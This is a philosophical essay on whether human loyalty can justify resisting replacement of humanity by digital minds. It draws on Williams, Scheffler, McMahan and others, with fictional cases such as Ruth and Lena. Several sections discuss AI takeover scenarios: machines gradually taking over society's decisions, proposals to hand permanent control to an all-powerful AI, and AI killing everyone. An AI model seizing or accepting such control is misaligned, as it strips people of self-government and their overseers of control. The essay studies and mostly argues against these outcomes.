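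Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, describes Buck, a white man who treats white people better because he disrespects black people, but who has never given much thought to anyone's moral status. Buck is plainly a racist, so racism doesn't require a belief that white people matter more. Jaquet thinks we should understand speciesism in the same way, since the point of the word is to let us draw lessons from the ethics of racism. If so, someone can be a speciesist without making any claim about humanity's importance, and Williams's modesty about that importance doesn't answer the charge of speciesism.

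Whether speciesism is wrong depends on what is wrong with racism. Singer thinks racists and speciesists both fail to give equal weight to equal interests. But perhaps the main thing wrong with Buck is his disrespect. Ruth can respect and even admire digital minds while still hoping that human beings won't die out.

The registrar might say that he, too, only wants his people to continue, but nobody's family comes to an end when people of different races marry and have children. Williams notes that the visitors couldn't merge with us in this way, and neither could digital minds. If they replaced us, no one alive today would have human descendants. The registrar also has power over the couple. Williams observes that critically minded people mostly distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. If machines ran the settlement, Ruth would belong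 to a subordinate group, like the Basques. As long as the residents control the energy, she is closer to the registrar than she would like, and has to be more careful about what she does in humanity's name.

### How much loyalty can justify

Jeff McMahan, a vegetarian, wrote his doctorate under Williams, who used to make fun of vegetarians. In *Bernard Williams: A Reminiscence*, McMahan recalls that he assumed Williams must have good arguments for eating meat. After Williams died, a friend sent McMahan *The Human Prejudice*, which he found "a profound disappointment".

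McMahan accepts that special relationships can give us stronger reasons to *help* some people. He has more reason to protect his own child than a stranger's. But not being a child's parent doesn't weaken his reason not to *kill* that child. So even if being human gives us a claim on one another's help, tormenting or killing a nonhuman with a similar mind isn't much less wrong than doing the same to a human. McMahan also thinks that belonging to the same species is a weak tie, like belonging to the same race or country. He has hardly more reason, for example, to help a stranger from his own country than one from abroad.

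This is partly unfair as a reply to the essay. Williams wasn't defending meat-eating, and he says that opponents of speciesism "quite often have a point" about how we treat animals. But McMahan's distinction between helping and harming is good, and Ruth should accept it. She can't justify enslaving or destroying digital minds by pointing out that they aren't human, but it doesn't follow that she has to build them.

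McMahan's claim about feeble ties helps her neighbour less than it seems to, because a person can have only a weak tie to each member of a group and still care strongly that the group continues. A Basque woman, for example, may feel no more obliged to rescue a Basque stranger than a French one, yet care enormously whether there will be any Basques in a hundred years.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, return to Williams's burning building. They doubt that people would send all the help they could if they heard that the human beings inside were permanently unconscious. They think that someone who could save either a permanently unconscious human being or a benevolent alien with a mind like ours must save the alien. But if both had such minds and she could save only one, they find it plausible that she may choose the human being. They suggest that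 this might be because human beings share a history during which they developed the capacities that make them persons.

On their account, this partiality is weak and applies only after we have met our duties to non-human persons. Presumably it could break a tie between one human and one alien, but could not justify saving one human instead of two aliens. They think, however, that a man may save his brother instead of two strangers. If 120 digital minds already existed and would die unless one resident gave up her energy, this loyalty would not justify her refusing. But before anyone has created the digital minds, even a weak reason may be enough to justify not creating them.

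The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a stronger reason to keep what we have. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose we could build a finer pyramid, but only by knocking down the old one. Cohen would keep the old one because he thought we should value particular valuable things, not just the amount of value in the world. He also thought people can value something for its connection with them, as a family might keep a battered table that a dead relative built. He believed we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, the second being that "they are us".

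Pugh and colleagues doubt that this rules out enhancing human beings, because people who live longer or think faster keep much of what was valuable about them. Replacement is more like knocking down the pyramid, so Cohen's argument is stronger against it. But he allowed that the new thing might be valuable enough to justify the loss. Pugh and colleagues also suspect him of *status quo bias*, a preference for things as they are just because they are that way. To test for this, we can imagine that the digital minds were here first and that someone proposed replacing them with us. Cohen could consistently say that the digital minds should stay. His argument wouldn't show that human beings are better than digital minds, but Ruth doesn't need to show that to object to replacement.

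### The ordinary idea of a human being

Grau thinks that loyalty to humanity looks arbitrary only because its critics misunderstand what "human" means. By his count, Savulescu says at least six times that species membership is arbitrary, arguing that it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. Grau replies that the word refers to an everyday idea of the kind of creature we are, an idea much older than genetics. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau notes that Patrone too doubts that Williams had a purely biological concept in mind.

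Savulescu asks us to imagine discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, and he concludes that species can't matter to us. Grau concludes instead that we would still regard these people as human. Jaquet, who isn't defending speciesism, makes a similar prediction about a baby whose parents are human but whose DNA has mutated so much that she could never have children with a human being. He expects most people to say that she is obviously human, and that any definition of species that excludes her isn't the one they had in mind.

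The philosopher Cora Diamond, whose work Grau draws on, points out that we don't eat our dead. The traits that Singer and Savulescu care about don't easily explain this, since a corpse can't think or suffer. Elizabeth Anderson's example is that a child has a right to learn a language, but even the cleverest chimpanzee does not, though it might be able to learn some. McMahan concedes that it is difficult to justify our treatment of the dead by looking only at individuals' characteristics. For him, the question is whether this counts against his theory or against the practice.

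Diamond's example shows that we have an idea of a human being that no list of mental traits captures. It doesn't show that every use we make of this idea is good, and neither Diamond nor Grau thinks that every use is. Both worry that people undervalue animals, and Grau finds the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling. He claims only that being human is one consideration among others, and leaves open how much it counts. He is also sceptical that argument will ever get the two sides to agree, because people like Singer trust a good theory over a familiar practice and people like Williams do the reverse. Even if he is right, someone who thinks that a practice needs no theory to support it can still ask what we would lose by giving the practice up.

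### If nobody came after us

Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, thinks most of us would be deeply dismayed, though the asteroid would take nothing from our own lives. He also thinks few of us would weigh the loss of all human joy against the end of torture and oppression before deciding how to feel. This suggests to him that we want the things we value to survive, and don't merely want whatever outcome is best.

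Much of the dismay would be for people we love, so he turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which human beings have become infertile. Nobody has to die early, but there will be no more people. Scheffler conjectures that people in this situation would lose confidence in much of what they do. Cancer research would lose most of its point, and so would efforts to keep a tradition or a nation going. Even reading novels or eating well might mean less to them. (He makes exceptions for relief from severe pain, for friendship, and perhaps for Monopoly, which was pointless to begin with.)

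Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Nobody calls it a global emergency that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, but in James's novel the absence of future generations is a catastrophe, even though we would never have met them. One might object that the last generation would simply be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies that well-programmed nursing robots wouldn't make people calm about the end of humanity. He has no surveys to support any of this and calls it conjecture, but it would explain why so many people think extinction is bad without having to be told how happy later generations would be.

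Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from our existing attachments, not from a duty to promote the good. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in their review of the book, set out four kinds of reason. We have an interest in humanity's survival because our own activities would lose value if it ended soon. We also love humanity for its own sake. We want the things we value to last, which requires people to go on valuing them. Finally, the relationship between generations is something like reciprocity, because later people depend on us for their living conditions and we depend on them to give much of what we do its point.

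Meijers and Wolters find these reasons fairly weak. Rich people might have similar reasons to end poverty, but these would be trivial beside the fact that poverty is terrible for the poor. The comparison is less damaging when the beings in the position of the poor don't exist yet. The reviewers also suggest that if people can't lead worthwhile lives without a human future, we may owe it to *one another* to provide one. Ruth could then complain to her neighbour that he is damaging the lives of people who already exist, which Scheffler's prerogative didn't allow her to do. How serious that complaint is depends on whether Scheffler's conjecture is true, and on whether people would mind as much if somebody other than humans came after them.

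### Who counts as "us"

Scheffler takes up this last question in a footnote. He imagines that human beings are about to disappear, but that a new species of intelligent, non-human persons will suddenly appear on earth. If that restored our confidence in what we do, perhaps we care that there will be people, of whatever species. Or perhaps we care that somebody will share our values and continue our traditions. Human survival would then be neither necessary nor sufficient, because non-human heirs with our values might do just as well, and human beings without those values would not be enough.

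He guesses that the newcomers would be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but that we wouldn't think them as good as human beings. We like to imagine the future as a place where we would still be at home, so that dying is like leaving a party early. He doubts that a new species could give us that feeling.

He may be right about a species that appears from nowhere, but digital minds could grow up among us. Suppose one learned Ruth's grandmother's songs from Ruth and kept singing them after Ruth died. That might comfort her more than a human population in the year 5000 that had never heard of the songs. In a blog post on Scheffler, Crocker (2021) says he would care about people many centuries from now almost as much if none of them were descended from him, and suggests that Scheffler should separate succession from procreation even further.

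Successors could carry on some human projects better than others. They could finish a physicist's work, and perhaps keep a language alive, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer. A song also needs someone to hear it. If the successors felt nothing, they could preserve the songs of Ruth's grandmother only as a recording does.

Wallace thinks the humanity we love is a biological species together with its history, which has sustained a great many cultural and personal meanings. This helps explain why we would mind if human beings survived but forgot everything their ancestors had cared about, and why keeping the culture without the species might not be enough. Wallace notes that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on our limitations, and that changing these too drastically might make the activities less valuable. A runner's record is impressive because legs get tired. Similarly,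 a concerto might not mean what it meant to us if it were played by a mind that could copy itself and learn the violin in a second.

A shared past doesn't settle who belongs either. Pugh and colleagues say that we share our history only with other human beings, but a newborn has taken no part in that history. She will inherit it because people will bring her up among them, and in principle they could bring up a digital mind too. The silicon people in Savulescu's example count as human for much the same reason, because they have been our neighbours, spouses and children all along. Nobody has to decide in advance exactly which beings could join us in this way, but the designer of a new kind of mind can't make it one of us just by announcing that it is.

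Some people in AI already call the machines humanity's children, and Ruth's neighbour may come to think of his digital minds as his own children. If they lived with the residents for long enough, Ruth might agree that they were part of "us" and extend her loyalty to them. That loyalty still wouldn't give her a reason to make way for them, just as parents who adopt a child have one more person to look after but no reason to ask their older children to leave.

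## Applying the tests to four ways of being replaced

Ruth's answer to the adviser may depend on how the digital minds would replace humanity. They or their makers might kill everyone. People might survive but lose control of their world. People might freely have so few children that AI systems eventually replace them. Or people might gradually change into their own successors. The table shows how far each test supports someone who refuses to go along in each case.

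| Test | Killing | Loss of control | Fewer children | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Supports refusing | Supports people whose commitments need self-government | Supports refusing to help or approve, but also supports people who want no children | Supports refusing, especially under pressure |
| Love | Supports refusing | Gives some support, since loved ones would live at the machines' mercy | Gives little support, since nobody she loves dies early | Depends on whether the people she loves survive the change |
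| Scheffler's prerogative | Permits people to live out their lives | Permits less, since people would lose less | May not even permit having a child | Permits refusing only if changing is a sacrifice |
| Internal reasons | Almost nobody has a reason to accept | People who fear something worse may have one | Many have reasons to have no children, fewer to want AI heirs | Many have a reason to take a particular step |
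| Loyalty to humanity | Supports refusing | Gives some support, since humanity continues under someone else's rule | Supports refusing to help or approve | Depends on whether the successors are still "us" |

### Killing

One can condemn the killing without relying on Williams's objection. Anyone who thinks a surgeon mustn't kill one patient to save five others already has a reason to condemn it. So does a Kantian, who won't trade a person's life against other goods, and so does someone who thinks morality consists of rules that nobody could reasonably reject, because the people about to die could reasonably reject a rule that allowed it. Strict utilitarians are the main exception, since for them enough happy successors could outweigh the terror and the lost years.

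The horror of a massacre does not count against every kind of replacement. Shiller ruled out force, so someone who agrees with him can condemn the killing as strongly as Ruth does and still ask her what is wrong with the gentler ways.

### Losing control

Will Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, thinks we are approaching a point where machines could take over key decisions throughout global society. They could do so without seizing anything because, as Hendrycks points out, people may stand by while economic forces wear away their influence. For example, a firm lets an AI system set its prices because its competitors do, and a town lets one write its budget because the result is cheaper. After thirty years, people still vote, but their votes decide very little.

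How much this matters to someone's integrity depends on what she has built her life around. Ruth could still sing her grandmother's songs and a gardener might hardly notice, but a woman who spent her career winning self-government for her town would lose her life's work. In this respect the machines would resemble Williams's visitors from space, who wanted to manage us for our own good.

The case is also less stable than the other three. Everyone Ruth loves would be alive, but only as long as the machines allowed it. If the machines later decided to stop supporting people, nobody could prevent it, so her reasons for resisting the killing are also reasons not to give up control.

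In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that permanent rule by a (hopefully benevolent) AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and was more afraid that everyone might die. He therefore has an internal reason to prefer being ruled to being killed, as a man facing a robber has a reason to hand over his wallet. It doesn't follow that he has a reason to help create the situation that forces this choice.

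### Having fewer children

Suppose that over two centuries people have fewer and fewer children because they would rather do other things. The last of them die old and well looked after, and AI systems take their place. Nobody has killed, robbed or deceived anyone. Most moral views give little reason to condemn this. Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children a terrible crime, but his reason would not apply if the successors were happy. Williams's objection therefore has to succeed without support from other moral objections.

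The objection doesn't show that childless people act wrongly. A cellist who would rather play than raise a family has commitments too, and telling her to have a baby for the sake of the species would treat her much as the utilitarian treats George. The objection helps Ruth when the adviser says that, because the outcome is better, she should no longer mind, close her language school and stop trying to persuade young people to have families. He hasn't connected this advice with anything she cares about. She can keep campaigning for cheaper housing and longer parental leave. If she loses, she will have good reason to grieve, but it is much less clear that anyone has wronged her.

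The adviser might also tell people that having children is wrong. On the settlement's figures, the energy a child uses over 80 years would give digital minds 9,520 more units of wellbeing than it gives the child. If a woman would lose the equivalent of ten good years by not having the child she wants, Scheffler's original rule permits her to have it only if *M* is at least 952. That is more than twice the value at which a comfortable woman may keep her $10,000 while a stranger dies. A woman who gives up the child for this reason is hardly just following her own wishes, and she can complain, as George could, that she is expected to step aside from what matters most to her because of a calculation.

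People who choose not to have children also aren't choosing a successor to humanity. Human beings could die out gradually and leave the planet to other animals. For AI systems to take over, somebody has to build them and put them in charge, and people who merely didn't want children haven't agreed to that.

### Changing by degrees

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want AI to replace us from people who want to become something else by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres regards both groups as favouring extinction, since both expect our biological species to be replaced. Sauchelli, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, suggests instead that if some AI systems could be some of us, a future in which only AI systems survive might not always be one in which we have died out.

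It seems better to ask what happens to particular people. Suppose Ruth gets a hearing implant at 60 and a memory implant at 75, and by 120 has very little of her original body left. If she chose each step for her own reasons and still knows the songs, her family would probably say she had changed a great deal, not that something had replaced her.

Another way to be replaced is to be copied. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine humanoid robots that gradually take over from individual people by learning to imitate them. They borrow the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl, Josie, commissions a perfect likeness of her and wants a robot, Klara, to study Josie's manner closely enough to become her daughter if Josie dies. But Josie's mother wanted to save Josie, and a robot that behaves exactly like her might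 be a comfort without being what her mother wanted. If people "change" into their successors in this way, anyone who loves them has the same reason to object as if they had died.

Scheffler's prerogative wouldn't let Ruth refuse an implant that made her life go better, since she would sacrifice nothing by accepting it. She would do better to appeal to integrity, because she may care more about living a human life than a more comfortable one. She may need that argument if employers start to expect implants.

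### The keener colleague

Lena designs AI systems and thinks that nobody should build humanity's successor. A laboratory that is trying to build one offers her a job. Her former supervisor tells her that if she turns it down, the job will go to a colleague who is eager to see humanity replaced and will build the successor sooner than she would.

George was told much the same about his rival, and Williams's main points also apply to Lena. The keener her colleague is, the stronger her duty would be to do work she abhors. Like George, she objects to the project itself, not to how she would feel working on it. If she refuses, she will be less responsible for the result than the man who built it.

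The two cases differ in what counts as a bad outcome. The older chemist and George both dislike the weapons, so they can agree that slower research is better. But an adviser who takes the point of view of the universe, and expects the successors to be happier than we are, should normally want the keen colleague to have the job. Only someone who shares Lena's fears can tell her to take the job in order to slow things down. That advice serves what she already wants, so she can't dismiss it as alien to her. She has to decide whether she mainly wants humanity to continue, in which case the job might serve her purpose, or whether she also can't bear to build its replacement herself.

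She would also give up less than George by refusing, since she can probably find other work, and she has some reason to distrust an argument that ends with her accepting a large salary.

Lena's effect is also harder to predict than George's. If George works slowly, the laboratory has fewer weapons. If Lena works carefully, she might make the successor safer, or she might make it reliable enough for people to hand over control sooner. Nobody can estimate the chance that it kills everyone to a tenth of a percentage point, but with eight billion people alive, a difference that small amounts to eight million expected deaths. Suppose the chance is 10% with her colleague in the post. If Lena would lower it to 9.9%, she looks more like Jim than George, and Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. But if she would raise it to 10.1%, accepting the post would add eight million expected deaths.

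Williams stipulates that someone else will take George's job, but Lena has to find out whether this is true of hers. If the laboratory has a hundred posts and only thirty keen people can fill them, seventy refusals would slow it considerably. But if seventy reluctant researchers each accept because they think someone keener is waiting, they will help build something none of them wants. Her colleague may also have heard that she will take the job if he doesn't. Unless she has good evidence that the laboratory can easily replace her and that she would make the project safer, his enthusiasm gives her little reason to join.

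### Who may decide

Even if the colleague is right that the world would be better with the successors in it, he may have no right to bring this about. A doctor can know that her patient would live longer without cigarettes, but she may not break into his house and take them. A strict utilitarian will say that whether she may do so depends entirely on the effects of breaking in. Most other people think that the patient has a right to make his own decisions about his life, even bad ones.

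Lavazza and Vilaça ask who could decide on a project of replacement "in the absence of universal agreement". The people best placed to carry out such a project may have very different views from everyone else. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines *handoverism* as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports this, and says that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denies that he or the company supports it. The estimate is one observer's impression, but even if it is far too high, people at AI companies can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

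Consent can make a replacement permissible that would otherwise be wrong, but it can't show that anybody ought to consent. Ruth may give away her house, and whoever accepts it does her no wrong, but that is no reason for her to give it away.

Whose consent counts depends on what people would give up. Only Ruth can agree to her own death, or to the gradual alteration of her own mind. Couples can decide for themselves whether to have children, and children who are never conceived have no say because they never exist. Putting AI systems in charge would affect everyone who had to live under them. If 60% of the world voted for it, the other 3.2 billion people would lose control of their world against their will. People accept losing elections partly because they can try again, which a permanent handover would prevent. It would also bind their grandchildren, who, unlike children never conceived,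 would have to live with the result. A majority might therefore approve a trial period that later voters could end, but it is hard to see how it could approve a permanent handover. If digital minds already existed, they would need a say too, and some might not want to be in charge.

The man Teslo met hadn't consented in any useful sense either, since he thought nobody could stop superintelligence. Suppose an arsonist tells you that your house will burn down next week whatever you do, and offers to buy it cheaply today. You might sell, but he couldn't truthfully say that you were happy to let it go.

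### An heir in reserve

People might agree more readily to successors that took over only if humanity was dying anyway, which is what Lavazza and Vilaça propose. They believe that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that the universe would be poorer without us, which Williams would deny. A changing climate or an incurable virus might one day kill us slowly enough to leave time to prepare, so they think we should consider building robots to carry on some of what is valuable about us.

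There probably couldn't be a robot for everyone. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to leave out criminals, whether to favour the young, and whether writers or old people should come first because they have felt and experienced more. They also worry that a society of kind, submissive Klaras might not flourish. They doubt that voters could settle such questions, so they suggest that people might vote to let a machine-learning algorithm choose the successors' traits. But somebody would have to tell the algorithm what counts as a good choice. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, Lavazza and Vilaça accept that there is no objective "view from nowhere" to supply a universal standard. The people who train the algorithm would therefore face the same disagreement.

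Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that the proposal may accept extinction too quickly, and that the effort might do more good if it went into preventing extinction. For example, if a network of friendly AI systems could stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with our successors, the network could presumably stop it from killing us. Erler also doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much, since few of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even if we used them to finish a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Lavazza and Vilaça think even unconscious robots might do something valuable, because they could try to restart life from chemicals and speed up its evolution towards conscious beings.

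They answer the complaint about priorities in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) by saying that we can try to prevent extinction and take out an "insurance policy" at the same time, and that nobody should create successors to hasten our end. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) rejects Torres's description of their work as "digital eugenics" and insists that they advocate neither extinction nor replacement. That denial is fair to their main argument. The original article does briefly imagine replacing people to get a more just and less violent society, but it calls this unattainable today and raises the question of who could decide.

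The proposal is more like a will than insurance, because the people who arrange it won't be there to benefit. Ruth could support it without giving up anything she cares about, and she might be glad to have the songs included. But just as making a will doesn't give anyone a reason to die, the proposal doesn't support replacing people who could go on living.

Someone who opposes any succession can reply that having successors ready might lead to humanity being replaced too early. To prepare them, we would have to build machines capable of running the world without us. If a virus then threatened everyone, and switching on the robots cost a tenth as much as searching for a cure, the people in charge might give up the search too soon. That is a good reason to keep the robots few and never to let whoever controls them decide when humanity is past saving. It might be safer still to leave only an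 archive of books, seeds and recordings, though somebody would have to find it.
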